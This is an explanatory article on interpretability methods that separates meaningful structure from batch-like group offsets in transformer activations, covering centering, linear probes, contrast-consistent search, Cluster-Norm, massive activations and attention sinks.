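# Telling meaningful structure from batch-like artifacts in neural network activations

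## Activations, group offsets and batch effects

Interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's activations to work out how it arrives at its output. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one point in its processing, for one word or one input. When researchers plot or classify thousands of activations, the vectors often fall into groups according to the part of the network or the set of prompts they came from. This separation may be a clue to what the network computes. It may also have a less informative cause, such as a constant added to every vector in one group, a difference in vector length, or the fact that only one set of prompts came from multiple-choice exams. Biologists who measure gene activity have dealt with the same problem, which they call batch effects, for two decades, and much of the vocabulary and statistics comes from them.

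### Where activations come from

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token starts as a learned vector called an embedding, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

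Each layer makes two additions. An attention block moves information between tokens: for each token it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and earlier ones, and multiplies the result by a matrix. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the sum. In words, after any layer

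residual stream = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far.

Each term after the embedding is a component output, the vector that one block adds. The same survey gives the formula for a standard MLP block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the input, the W's are matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The last term, b₂, is part of every output of that block and is the same for every token of every text. Some models leave such terms out, but a block's average output can still be nonzero.

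Before a block takes its input from the residual stream, a normalization layer rescales it. LayerNorm, introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016), takes one token's vector, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. According to *Beyond Importance* (2026), GPT-2 small uses LayerNorm and Qwen2.5-1.5B uses RMSNorm. Neither method's output depends on the length of the incoming vector, so doubling every coordinate leaves the output unchanged.

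LayerNorm removes only the part of a group difference that is equal in all coordinates, and it rescales the rest. This is because the mean it subtracts is a single number, averaged over the coordinates of one vector, whereas the mean of a group is a vector, averaged over many activations.

### How researchers look for groups

Activations have too many dimensions to plot directly, so researchers compress them. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original coordinates with new axes at right angles to one another. The first axis is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest variance among those left. Researchers usually plot the first two. *UMAP* (2018) describes a nonlinear method, also called UMAP, that links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points on a page so that linked points stay close. It shows clusters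 well, but the picture depends on settings such as the number of neighbours. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, applied both methods to GPT-2 and LLaMa and reported a clear separation between attention and MLP outputs.

Unlike PCA and UMAP, which produce pictures, a linear probe produces a number. The researcher takes activations with known labels, fits a weighted sum of the coordinates to predict the label, and measures how often the prediction is right. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the label, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers of the network may not use it.

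### Batch effects

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which genes are more active in tumours than in healthy tissue. A technician measures all the tumour samples on Monday and all the healthy ones on Tuesday, after opening a new bottle of reagent. The new reagent makes the readings for five hundred genes slightly too high. The tumour and healthy readings now differ for those genes, and no analysis of the measurements can show whether the disease or the reagent is the cause. The day's effect on the readings is called a batch effect. The link between day and disease is called confounding, and here it is complete because neither varies without the other. If the technician had measured half of each kind of sample on each day, the laboratory could have compared tumour with healthy tissue within a day.

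Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, write down the model behind ComBat, a standard correction method. The measured activity of a gene is its overall level, plus the effect of the sample's condition, plus a shift that belongs to the batch, plus random error multiplied by a factor that also belongs to the batch. With coordinates in place of genes, and groups of activations in place of batches, this becomes

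observation = content + group offset + group scale × noise.

Either the offset or the scale can reflect a real difference between groups rather than an artifact. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a study that combines laboratory perturbation experiments with patient samples, where the patients vary more for reasons unrelated to technique.

The batch-effect model does not carry over to neural networks unchanged. A laboratory instrument has random error, but a network run twice on the same prompt gives the same activation, apart from rounding. The "noise" here is therefore the variation among inputs that the researcher has not accounted for. Scale factors are also harder to justify. Genes are distinct things, so it makes sense to scale each one separately, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues argued that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, without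 changing the network's behaviour. An offset is still an offset after such a rotation, but separate scale factors generally no longer correspond to individual coordinates. The argument does not hold exactly in practice, since Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that individual coordinates do have special significance, which they tentatively attributed to the optimizer used in training. The offset is still the part of the batch-effect model that transfers best to networks.

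The bigger difficulty is that content and offset cannot be observed separately. Adding any vector to the content of every activation in a group and subtracting it from that group's offset leaves every observation unchanged. A researcher can measure the group's mean activation minus the overall mean. From here on, "group offset" means this measured difference, which includes whatever the group's content has in common. Harrar and Shaham (2026), in *Revisiting batch effect correction*, avoid the problem by making an assumption. In their more general model, a measurement can be any invertible function of a biological state and a batch, and the two are assumed to be statistically independent. The average content is then the same in every batch, so a difference between batches must come from the batch. This assumption is reasonable when a laboratory splits one blood sample between two machines,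 but much less reasonable when one group of activations comes from questions about chemistry and the other from poems.

### A small gap in a thousand dimensions

A small offset in each coordinate can produce an impressive separation between groups. For example, two groups of equal size in 1,000 dimensions might have means 8 apart, with each coordinate varying independently within each group and following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the gap is spread evenly, the means differ by 8/√1,000, or about 0.25 standard deviations, in each coordinate. The two distributions in any single coordinate are then nearly identical, and someone who looked only at that coordinate could guess the group correctly about 55% of the time. The gap also adds little to the total variance. Each group mean is 4 away from the overall mean, so the gap contributes 4² = 16 to a total of 1,016,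 or 1.6%.

A linear classifier can add up the coordinates. Over 1,000 coordinates, the gaps between the group means sum to about 253, while the standard deviation of the summed noise is only √1,000, or about 32, because the noise is independent. Along the line joining the two means, each group is a bell curve, and the centres are 8 standard deviations apart. The best linear classifier cuts halfway between them, so it misclassifies a point only if the point is more than 4 standard deviations from its group's mean, in the direction of the other group. This happens about 3 times in 100,000, which gives an accuracy of 99.997%.

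PCA gives the same line as its first principal component, because the variance is 1 + 16 = 17 along the gap and 1 in every other direction. In a finite sample the match is approximate, but with 1,000 activations the cosine between the component and the gap is already about 0.97. The standard two-component plot would show two clearly separated clouds, even though it would display less than 2% of the variance. The gap hardly changes the distances between individual points, which are typically 44.7 within a group and 45.4 between groups. A method built on nearest neighbours, such as UMAP, may therefore separate these groups less cleanly than PCA does.

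So in high dimensions, a probe can easily reach near-perfect accuracy even when the offset between groups is small by any other measure. A change of prompt template might well produce an offset of that size.

### What follows from equal means

When all groups have the same mean, no linear predictor of the group does better than a constant guess. Much of the debate about offsets depends on this fact, which has a short proof for squared loss.

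Let z be 1 for activations in group A and 0 for the others, let p be the share of activations in A, and suppose both groups have the same mean μ. A linear predictor estimates z as b + w·x for an activation x.

1. The average of z times x is pμ, because only group A contributes to it. The average of z times the average of x is also pμ. The covariance of z with every coordinate of x is therefore zero, and so is its covariance with any weighted sum w·x.
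2. The mean squared error of the guess is at least the variance of z − w·x. With zero covariance, that variance is Var(z) + Var(w·x), which cannot be less than Var(z).
3. Guessing p for every activation has a mean squared error of exactly Var(z). No choice of w and b improves on it.

With more than two groups, the same argument applies to each group in turn. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing a chosen concept from activations, proves that if the group means are equal, no linear predictor beats a constant under any loss that is convex in the prediction, including the cross-entropy loss commonly used to fit probes. For such a loss, replacing each activation with its group's mean never makes a linear predictor worse on average. If the means are equal, this replaces every activation with the same vector, so the predictor's output is constant. The paper also proves the converse for cross-entropy,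 that the group means must be equal if no linear predictor beats a constant.

Suppose a researcher centers each group by subtracting the group's mean from its members. Every group then has a mean of zero, and a linear probe refitted to the same data falls to chance. Centering guarantees this result whether the offset was a batch artifact or the most important thing the network computed, so the result is not evidence about what caused the offset.

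*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out several limits of the theorem. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the group, for instance from a difference in spread. A linear score can also rank members of one group above members of the other more often than not, because ranking is not a convex loss. Plain accuracy is not a convex loss either. Suppose nine tenths of group A lie at −1 and one tenth at +9, and group B is the mirror image. Both means are zero, so a least-squares probe makes the same prediction for every point, but a cut at zero classifies 90% of the points correctly.

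The equality also holds only for the data used to compute the means. In high dimensions, errors in the estimated means can separate the groups in new data. Suppose the means in the 1,000-dimension example come from 500 activations per group. Each estimate is off by a distance of about 1.4, so centering new activations with these estimates leaves the groups' true means about 2 apart. Given enough new data to find the direction, a linear classifier could be right 84% of the time. If groups in new data are still separable after centering, estimation error alone may explain it.

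### Three kinds of offset

Some offsets are accidents of data collection, most clearly when prompts come from different sources. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that used activations at layer 32 of a language model to identify which of three reasoning modes a question called for, with 100% accuracy. But each mode had its own source dataset, and a probe for the dataset also scored 100%. The researchers used regression to remove from the activations what they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three classes, and they concluded that format explained the separation entirely.

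That conclusion is too strong. Regressing out the dataset label amounts to centering each dataset (apart from some shrinkage in the variant they used). Because each reasoning mode had its own dataset, the probe would have dropped to chance even if the model had represented the modes perfectly. Format is a very plausible explanation, since the datasets look so different on the page, but these data cannot show that it is the only one.

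Other offsets are constants that the network's computation depends on, although they carry no information about the input. The MLP term b₂ is one by construction. Another appears at the first position of a text, where Ning and colleagues found that activation vectors in the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMa were far longer than at any other position. LLaMa's training places a special marker at the start of every text, but other tokens in first position produce the effect too. Ning and colleagues cite earlier work according to which these vectors act partly as a bias term. In a plot, first-position activations would form a distant cluster that is not a measurement error but does not indicate what the text is about.

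Other offsets vary with the meaning of the input. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tested six multilingual models on five languages and found that linear probes could identify the input's language throughout the network. Nonlinear probes did less than one percentage point better on average. The offset between prompts a model refuses and prompts it answers is directly linked to behaviour. Researchers compute this vector by averaging the model's activations over refused prompts and subtracting the average over matched prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues review experiments in which intervening along the vector strongly changed how readily the model refused. Centering each set of prompts separately as a routine cleaning step would have removed it.

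Artifacts of data collection, constants the network needs and meaningful signals can all appear as differences between mean vectors, and a single measured offset can be a mixture of them. For example, the average output of an MLP block contains the output bias b₂ plus whatever the block typically computes for the texts in the sample.

Whether an offset is a nuisance depends on the research question. Li, Lücken and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration* that batch effects have no universally agreed definition, and define them as variation that differs systematically between batches and is irrelevant to the biological question. Under this definition, differences between donors are a batch effect for someone looking for cell types that all people share, but the object of study for someone interested in how people differ. It is clearer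 to use "batch effect" for variation that comes from how the measurements were produced, and "nuisance" for any variation that is irrelevant to the question, whatever its cause. The average difference between a model's activations for French and for English text is then not a batch effect, because the model processes the two languages differently. It is a nuisance to a researcher who asks whether the model represents true statements alike in both languages, but the main finding for one who asks how the model selects its output language.

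## The case for removing group offsets as nuisances

Researchers who routinely subtract offsets usually want to compare individual inputs, for example to find which sentences have similar meanings. A component shared by all the activations, or by all those in one group, does not help with this comparison and can be large enough to hide the differences that matter. On this view, an offset is a nuisance whatever produced it. Removing it should discard little useful information, because the information about individual inputs lies in the remainder.

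### How a shared offset distorts similarity

Most comparisons of this kind use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it, two activations with unrelated individual parts have a cosine of 9/10, or 0.90. If the individual parts are closely related, with a cosine of 0.8 between them, the cosine of the full activations rises only to 0.98. Two activations with unrelated individual parts of length 0.4 would also score 0.98. Subtracting the shared vector leaves only the individual parts, so the cosines become 0 for the unrelated pairs and 0.8 for the related one.

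A single offset shared by all activations doesn't affect PCA, which first subtracts the overall mean. It also doesn't affect clustering by distance, because adding the same vector to every point leaves the distances unchanged. But offsets that differ between groups can affect all three methods. In the 1,000-dimension example above, the difference between group offsets dominated the first principal component.

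Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found a shared offset in static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors. They subtracted the mean, ran PCA and deleted the top few components, roughly one for every hundred dimensions, whereas denoising normally deletes the weakest components. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. The deleted components largely encoded word frequency, which is a real property of words but irrelevant to rating their meanings, so the improvement does not imply that the deleted part was an artifact.

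Language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, and the offset in these vectors turned out to be much larger. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy, the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which is 0 if the vectors have no preferred direction. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Other similarities should be compared with this average. If the occurrences of one word have an average cosine of 0.95 and random words average 0.99, the occurrences are less alike than words picked by chance, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that the word keeps a stable meaning. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from each score and did not change the vectors.

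In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced the effect to individual coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's share. In later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the total. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. When they deleted one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

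They also tested whether the models depended on these coordinates by setting each one to zero and measuring the change in the predicted words. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions, which is good support for calling them a nuisance. However, the mismatch was milder in BERT, and rogue dimensions often mattered more than ordinary ones. The test is also easy to pass in the last layer, because the only remaining step is the conversion into word probabilities.

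Subtracting the mean brought most models closer to human similarity ratings, but it did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The rogue dimensions in those layers also varied enormously from token to token, and centering does not reduce variance. Standardization, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, helped in nearly every layer. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions responded especially to full stops and the first position. Ning and colleagues later reported very long vectors at the first position, an example of what researchers now call massive activations.

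The choice of correction can alter published results. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) re-examined a standard test for social bias, which uses cosine similarity to measure, for instance, whether male names lie closer than female names to words about careers. They centered the vectors and then whitened them, rescaling the data so that every direction had equal variance and no two were correlated. Before this correction, GPT-2's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Across seven models and ten tests, more than 30% of the results gained or lost significance, and effects moved in both directions. Agreement with human similarity ratings improved for the most anisotropic models, which is a reason to trust the correction there. But without an independent measure of the bias itself, it is hard to say which of the changed results are right.

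### Mean bias in language-model training

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, tracked a shared offset as it grew during training. Training with 4-bit numbers saves memory and time, but the format stores numbers in small blocks that each share one scale. A single extreme entry sets the scale for its block, which leaves only a few coarse levels for the ordinary entries. The researchers wanted to know where the extreme entries came from.

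They arranged the activations of l tokens as a matrix X with one row per token, and measured the strength of the mean vector μ by the ratio

R = ‖μ‖ / √(‖X‖² / l),

where ‖X‖² is the sum of all squared entries. In words, R is the length of the mean divided by the root-mean-square length of the activations. It is 0 if the activations cancel out and 1 if they are all identical. Its square is the mean's share of the average squared length. When all activations have the same length, R² is also the average cosine over all pairs, so R measures nearly the same thing as anisotropy.

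The mean also tends to line up with the strongest pattern in the data, for the following reason.

1. The singular value decomposition writes X as a sum of patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Pattern k has a strength σₖ, a direction vₖ in activation space, and a list of weights uₖ with one weight per token.
2. Averaging over the tokens gives μ = (1/√l) Σ σₖβₖvₖ, where βₖ is the sum of the weights in uₖ divided by √l.
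3. If a pattern's weights have mixed signs, they cancel and βₖ is near 0. If they are all equal, βₖ is 1 or −1. The mean therefore points along v₁ when the first pattern is much stronger than the rest and has the same sign for almost every token.

Both conditions held in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Late in training, at the input to the deepest layer's MLP block, the cosine between μ and v₁ approached 0.99. This is partly arithmetic, because the decomposition uses uncentered activations. If the mean accounts for half of the average squared length, and the variance around it in any one direction accounts for at most a twentieth, the cosine must exceed 0.99. So the alignment is mostly another sign that R is large, and standard PCA, which centers the activations first, would not show it.

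R generally increased over training, most clearly in the early and middle layers, while the mean stayed aligned with v₁. Cao and colleagues also measured R before and after the operations inside a layer. Early in training, both attention and MLP blocks increased R, and the MLP also changed the mean's direction. Later, most of the increase came from the MLP, while attention mainly changed the direction, so the blocks were adding to the offset as well as passing it on.

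Dividing the squared mean of a coordinate by the square of an entry in that coordinate measures how much the mean contributes to the entry. For the largest 0.1% of entries, this share was negligible early in training. In deep layers its median eventually reached about 95%, so the coordinate's mean was typically about 97% as large as the entry. Most of these "outliers" were therefore ordinary values of coordinates that are always large.

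Shifting the mean of a normal distribution can make extreme values much more common. A normally distributed coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 5 in absolute value about 6 times in ten million. With a mean of 3, it does so about 2% of the time, roughly 40,000 times as often. Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this result, assuming that values around the mean are normally distributed, and found that the centered activations of Qwen3-0.6B were much closer to a normal distribution than the raw ones.

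They identified the mean as the main source of the trouble but did not delete it. Their method, Averis, splits the activations into the mean and the remainder, rounds the two separately to 4 bits, multiplies each by the weight matrix, and adds the results. The network therefore still receives the full activation, apart from rounding. On Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary 4-bit training ended with a loss 2.70% above that of 16-bit training, and Averis reduced the gap to 1.19%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 1.03% to 0.81%. The evidence comes from two models of one family, and the long training runs simulated 4-bit arithmetic on other hardware. The results support handling the mean separately when it obscures everything else, but they do not show whether the network needs the mean.

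### Subtracting a mean for each language

Removing a separate mean from each group also assumes that the group's members share nothing the researcher wants to keep. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) made this assumption about languages in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*. They supposed that a sentence's vector is the sum of a meaning part and a language part that is similar for all sentences in that language. Frequent features such as function words would dominate a language's mean, while differences in meaning would average out.

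They estimated each language's mean vector from Wikipedia sentences and subtracted it. To test this, they took 3,000 sentences, found the sentence in another language with the most similar vector to each, and checked whether it was the translation. Across 30 language pairs, subtracting the means raised accuracy from 77.6% to 83.8% for multilingual BERT and from 88.3% to 92.3% for XLM-RoBERTa, a newer model. A linear map fitted to a small set of translated sentences reached 98.3% and 99.6%, so the languages differed by more than an offset.

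They also trained a linear classifier to identify the language. Centering reduced its accuracy on multilingual BERT from 96.0% to 85.3%, which they interpreted as the removal of language information. The drop is oddly small, because *LEACE* proves that a fully trained linear classifier should do no better than chance when the means are exactly equal. On static word embeddings, accuracy did fall to 2.3%, which is chance for 44 languages. For BERT, the subtracted means probably differed slightly from those of the classifier's training data. The translation test is better evidence in any case, because centering doesn't guarantee that a sentence will end up closer to its translation than to other sentences.

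*SHIFT* (2026), a paper on multilingual search, still uses mean subtraction as a baseline, along with a 2021 method called Language Information Removal, which deletes everything along the strongest singular directions of each language's vectors. When the mean is large, the first of these directions will be close to the direction of the mean, as in the decomposition by Cao and colleagues. But deleting a direction also deletes the differences between sentences along it, which subtraction keeps.

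Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, applied language centering to models that describe images. Using 4,146 image descriptions in English and ten other languages, they measured how much higher the cosine was between matching descriptions in two languages than between mismatched ones. Centering increased this difference from 0.18 to 0.66 in InternVL3.5-14B and from 0.09 to 0.69 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

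These gains come entirely from the mismatched pairs, whose average cosine fell from 0.65 and 0.81 to almost exactly 0. Centering more or less guarantees this, since the dot products between two centered groups average to zero over all pairs. The informative figure is the cosine between matching descriptions, which is the sum of the two numbers. It fell from 0.83 to 0.66 in InternVL and from 0.90 to 0.69 in Qwen. Descriptions of the same image therefore stayed similar after the shared part was removed, as the argument for centering requires.

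Zheng and colleagues nevertheless kept the language means when they modified the running model. In InternVL, shifting an intermediate layer's activations towards the English mean by only 0.3% of their length switched every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese response to English.

### Removing the effect of an added word

Sometimes the researcher creates the groups. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model internally represents a statement as true, without giving the probe any correct answers. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The activations differ both because the last word differs and because one answer is true and the other false. A probe could easily pick up the difference in wording instead of the difference in truth.

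CCS therefore subtracts the mean of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, by minimizing the average over questions of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards particular answers. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%.

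Centering is fairly safe here because truth varies within both groups. Some "Yes" texts are true and others are false, so subtracting one vector from all of them doesn't change the distance between the true and false ones. If every correct answer were "Yes", truth and the last word would be completely confounded, and centering would remove both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that truth is only one of many features that fit the CCS loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. This probe has zero loss because its two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. The proof does not show that a linear probe can learn every such property, so they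 also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers took movie reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and randomly added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On the language model Chinchilla-70B, the accuracy of CCS at identifying the review's sentiment fell to chance. Many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting point, had instead learned to tell Banana from Shed perfectly. PCA and a standard clustering method also separated the prompts by the added word instead of by sentiment. When the researchers used a more natural distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

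A word present in both versions of a prompt can mislead a method that depends on the difference between them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains this by supposing that the model also represents combinations of the label and the added word. The average difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions might then be d + e for Banana prompts and d − e for Shed prompts, where d is common to both groups and e comes from the combination. Subtracting means over the whole dataset removes d but leaves +e for one half and −e for the other, which the probe cannot distinguish from a pair of opposite answers. Subtracting means separately within the Banana prompts and the Shed prompts removes both d and e.

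Researchers usually don't know which distractions are present, so Cluster-Norm looks for them automatically. It averages the two activations in each pair, which should largely cancel the effects of the label and its truth, and then clusters the averages. Within each cluster, it centers and rescales the "positive" and "negative" activations separately. It then fits the probe as before, using either CCS or the first principal component of the differences within pairs. The table gives the accuracies that Laurito and colleagues report for Mistral-7B.

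| Distraction | Probe | Normalized over whole dataset | Normalized within clusters | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The improvement is large in three of the four rows. The test data received only the ordinary normalization, so the probes had found directions that also work outside the clusters. The method made no difference when a prompt asked for the answers of a careful "Professor Smith". That prompt changes what the model represents as true, and there is no separate distraction to remove.

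Cluster-Norm depends on the pair averages containing no information about the answer. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It could fail for movie reviews, for example, if the averages clustered by sentiment. Every "positive" label in one cluster would then be true and every one in another cluster false, so normalizing within clusters would remove the signal that the probe is supposed to find.

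*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses the same correction for a different purpose. It subtracts each cluster's mean from residual-stream activations before measuring the angles between directions that represent different concepts, because structure shared within a cluster would otherwise dominate the angles.

The difficulty that Farquhar and colleagues pointed out remains for unsupervised probes. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) notes that these probes need the desired feature to be the most prominent difference within the pairs, whereas a supervised probe only needs it to be present. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) compared several methods on normalized pairs and found that most still picked up the most prominent feature instead of the one the prompt asked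 about. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) offers a partial check by replacing the CCS search with an eigenvalue problem, which returns a ranked list of directions with a score for each. The scores indicate whether the pairs isolate a single feature, so a researcher can see when a competing feature has survived the centering.

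## The case for treating group offsets as part of the computation

Subtracting an offset can make inputs easier to compare, but the network's later layers use the activation with its offset included. A researcher who subtracts offsets by default may discard part of the computation. The clearest examples are constants that carry no information about the input, yet the network fails without them. In other cases the offset is informative because the property under study appears mainly as a difference between two means.

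### Massive activations

The vectors at the first position are very long because a few of their coordinates have enormous values. Sun, Chen and colleagues named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), where "activation" means a single coordinate, not the whole vector. They roughly define a massive activation as one whose size is above 100 and about 1,000 times the median. Only two of LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 coordinates meet this definition, and they do so at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values average about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median coordinate has a size of about 0.2.

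*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise at the first token and what then happens to them.

1. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so all of its attention weight goes to itself. The attention block then amounts to one fixed matrix, which turns almost any first token towards the same direction.
2. An MLP block in LLaMA multiplies two linear functions of its input. In one early block, a few output coordinates are roughly λ(s·h)², where h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. When h lines up with s, all of these coordinates become enormous together, in nearly fixed proportions.
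3. Later blocks only add to the residual stream. Their additions to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there, so the values persist.
4. One or a few blocks near the end of the network add values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which cancels them.

In each of seven LLaMA and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. First-position activations therefore have a huge group offset that depends very little on the first word.

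This history affects plots of component outputs. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP block in layer 2 adds the large values and the one in layer 31 removes them. At the first token, the outputs of these two blocks should lie far from all the others, on opposite sides of the plot. This separation by layer would be a real property of the network, not a measurement error, but it would show only where the network adds and removes a constant.

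### How an attention sink adds a constant

The large values matter mainly through their effect on attention. An attention head computes three vectors from each token's normalized activation: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of that token and of each earlier one, then converts these products into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output for the token is the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors.

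*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes an attention sink as a token that receives very large attention weights although it carries little information. A common explanation is that the weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations turn the first token into a sink.

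1. Two values of 2,557 and −1,507 among 4,096 coordinates give the first token's vector a root mean square of about 46. After RMSNorm divides by this number, they are about 55 and −32, while a typical coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Almost any first token thus becomes nearly the same vector.
2. The key and the value are linear functions of this vector, so they are also nearly the same for every text.
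3. In many heads, the queries of most other tokens point in roughly the same direction as this fixed key, so the first token receives most of the weight. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found in LLaMA3-8B that the sink's key is shorter than other keys and attracts weight because of its angle.
4. The head's output for a later token is

output = p·v + (1 − p)·m,

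where p is the weight on the sink, v is the sink's value vector, and m is the average of the other value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. Since v hardly changes from text to text, the term p·v is nearly constant as long as p is steady.

Sun, Chen and colleagues computed this term in LLaMA2-7B by adding up the contributions of both sink tokens. Within a layer, it was almost identical across tokens and across several prompts. An attention block's position in a plot of components depends on its average output, which includes this nearly constant term.

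However, the constant can be very small. Gu and colleagues trained small models in which every head had an extra learned key, paired with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and the massive activations disappeared. The validation loss was 3.72, against 3.73 for the standard model, so a sink that added nothing worked just as well. When they fixed the extra value vector at a large length, the sink returned to the first token. In existing models, *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) reports that the sink's value vector almost vanishes. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) finds it small but structured, and treats it as a bias shared by all tokens.

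The other factor in the formula, 1 − p, may matter more. If p is 0.9, the contribution of all the other tokens shrinks to a tenth. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this factor as a gate on the head's output. The sink's key and value are constant, but the weight on the sink can vary from token to token and can depend on the meaning of the text.

### Setting the constant to zero or to its mean

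Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether LLaMA2 depends on its massive activations. They changed these activations only in the layer where they first appear, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measured accuracy and perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of median-sized coordinates to zero had no such effect. Replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 texts from another collection kept perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 when the massive activations were set to zero and stayed at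 4.88 when they were replaced with their averages.

Replacing a value with its mean removes all variation between inputs but keeps the offset, whereas replacing it with zero also removes the offset. Only replacing it with zero does damage, so the trained network needs the offset even though it is constant and carries no information about the input. Centering subtracts the mean and keeps the variation, so in these coordinates it would discard the part that the network needs and keep the part that makes no measurable difference. Centering does no harm in a plot, but a cleaner plot would not be evidence that the offset was noise.

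Some image models behave the same way. DINOv2 models with "registers" have extra learned tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register's activation, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more language models. The table gives some of the models' perplexities on Wikipedia text.

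| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
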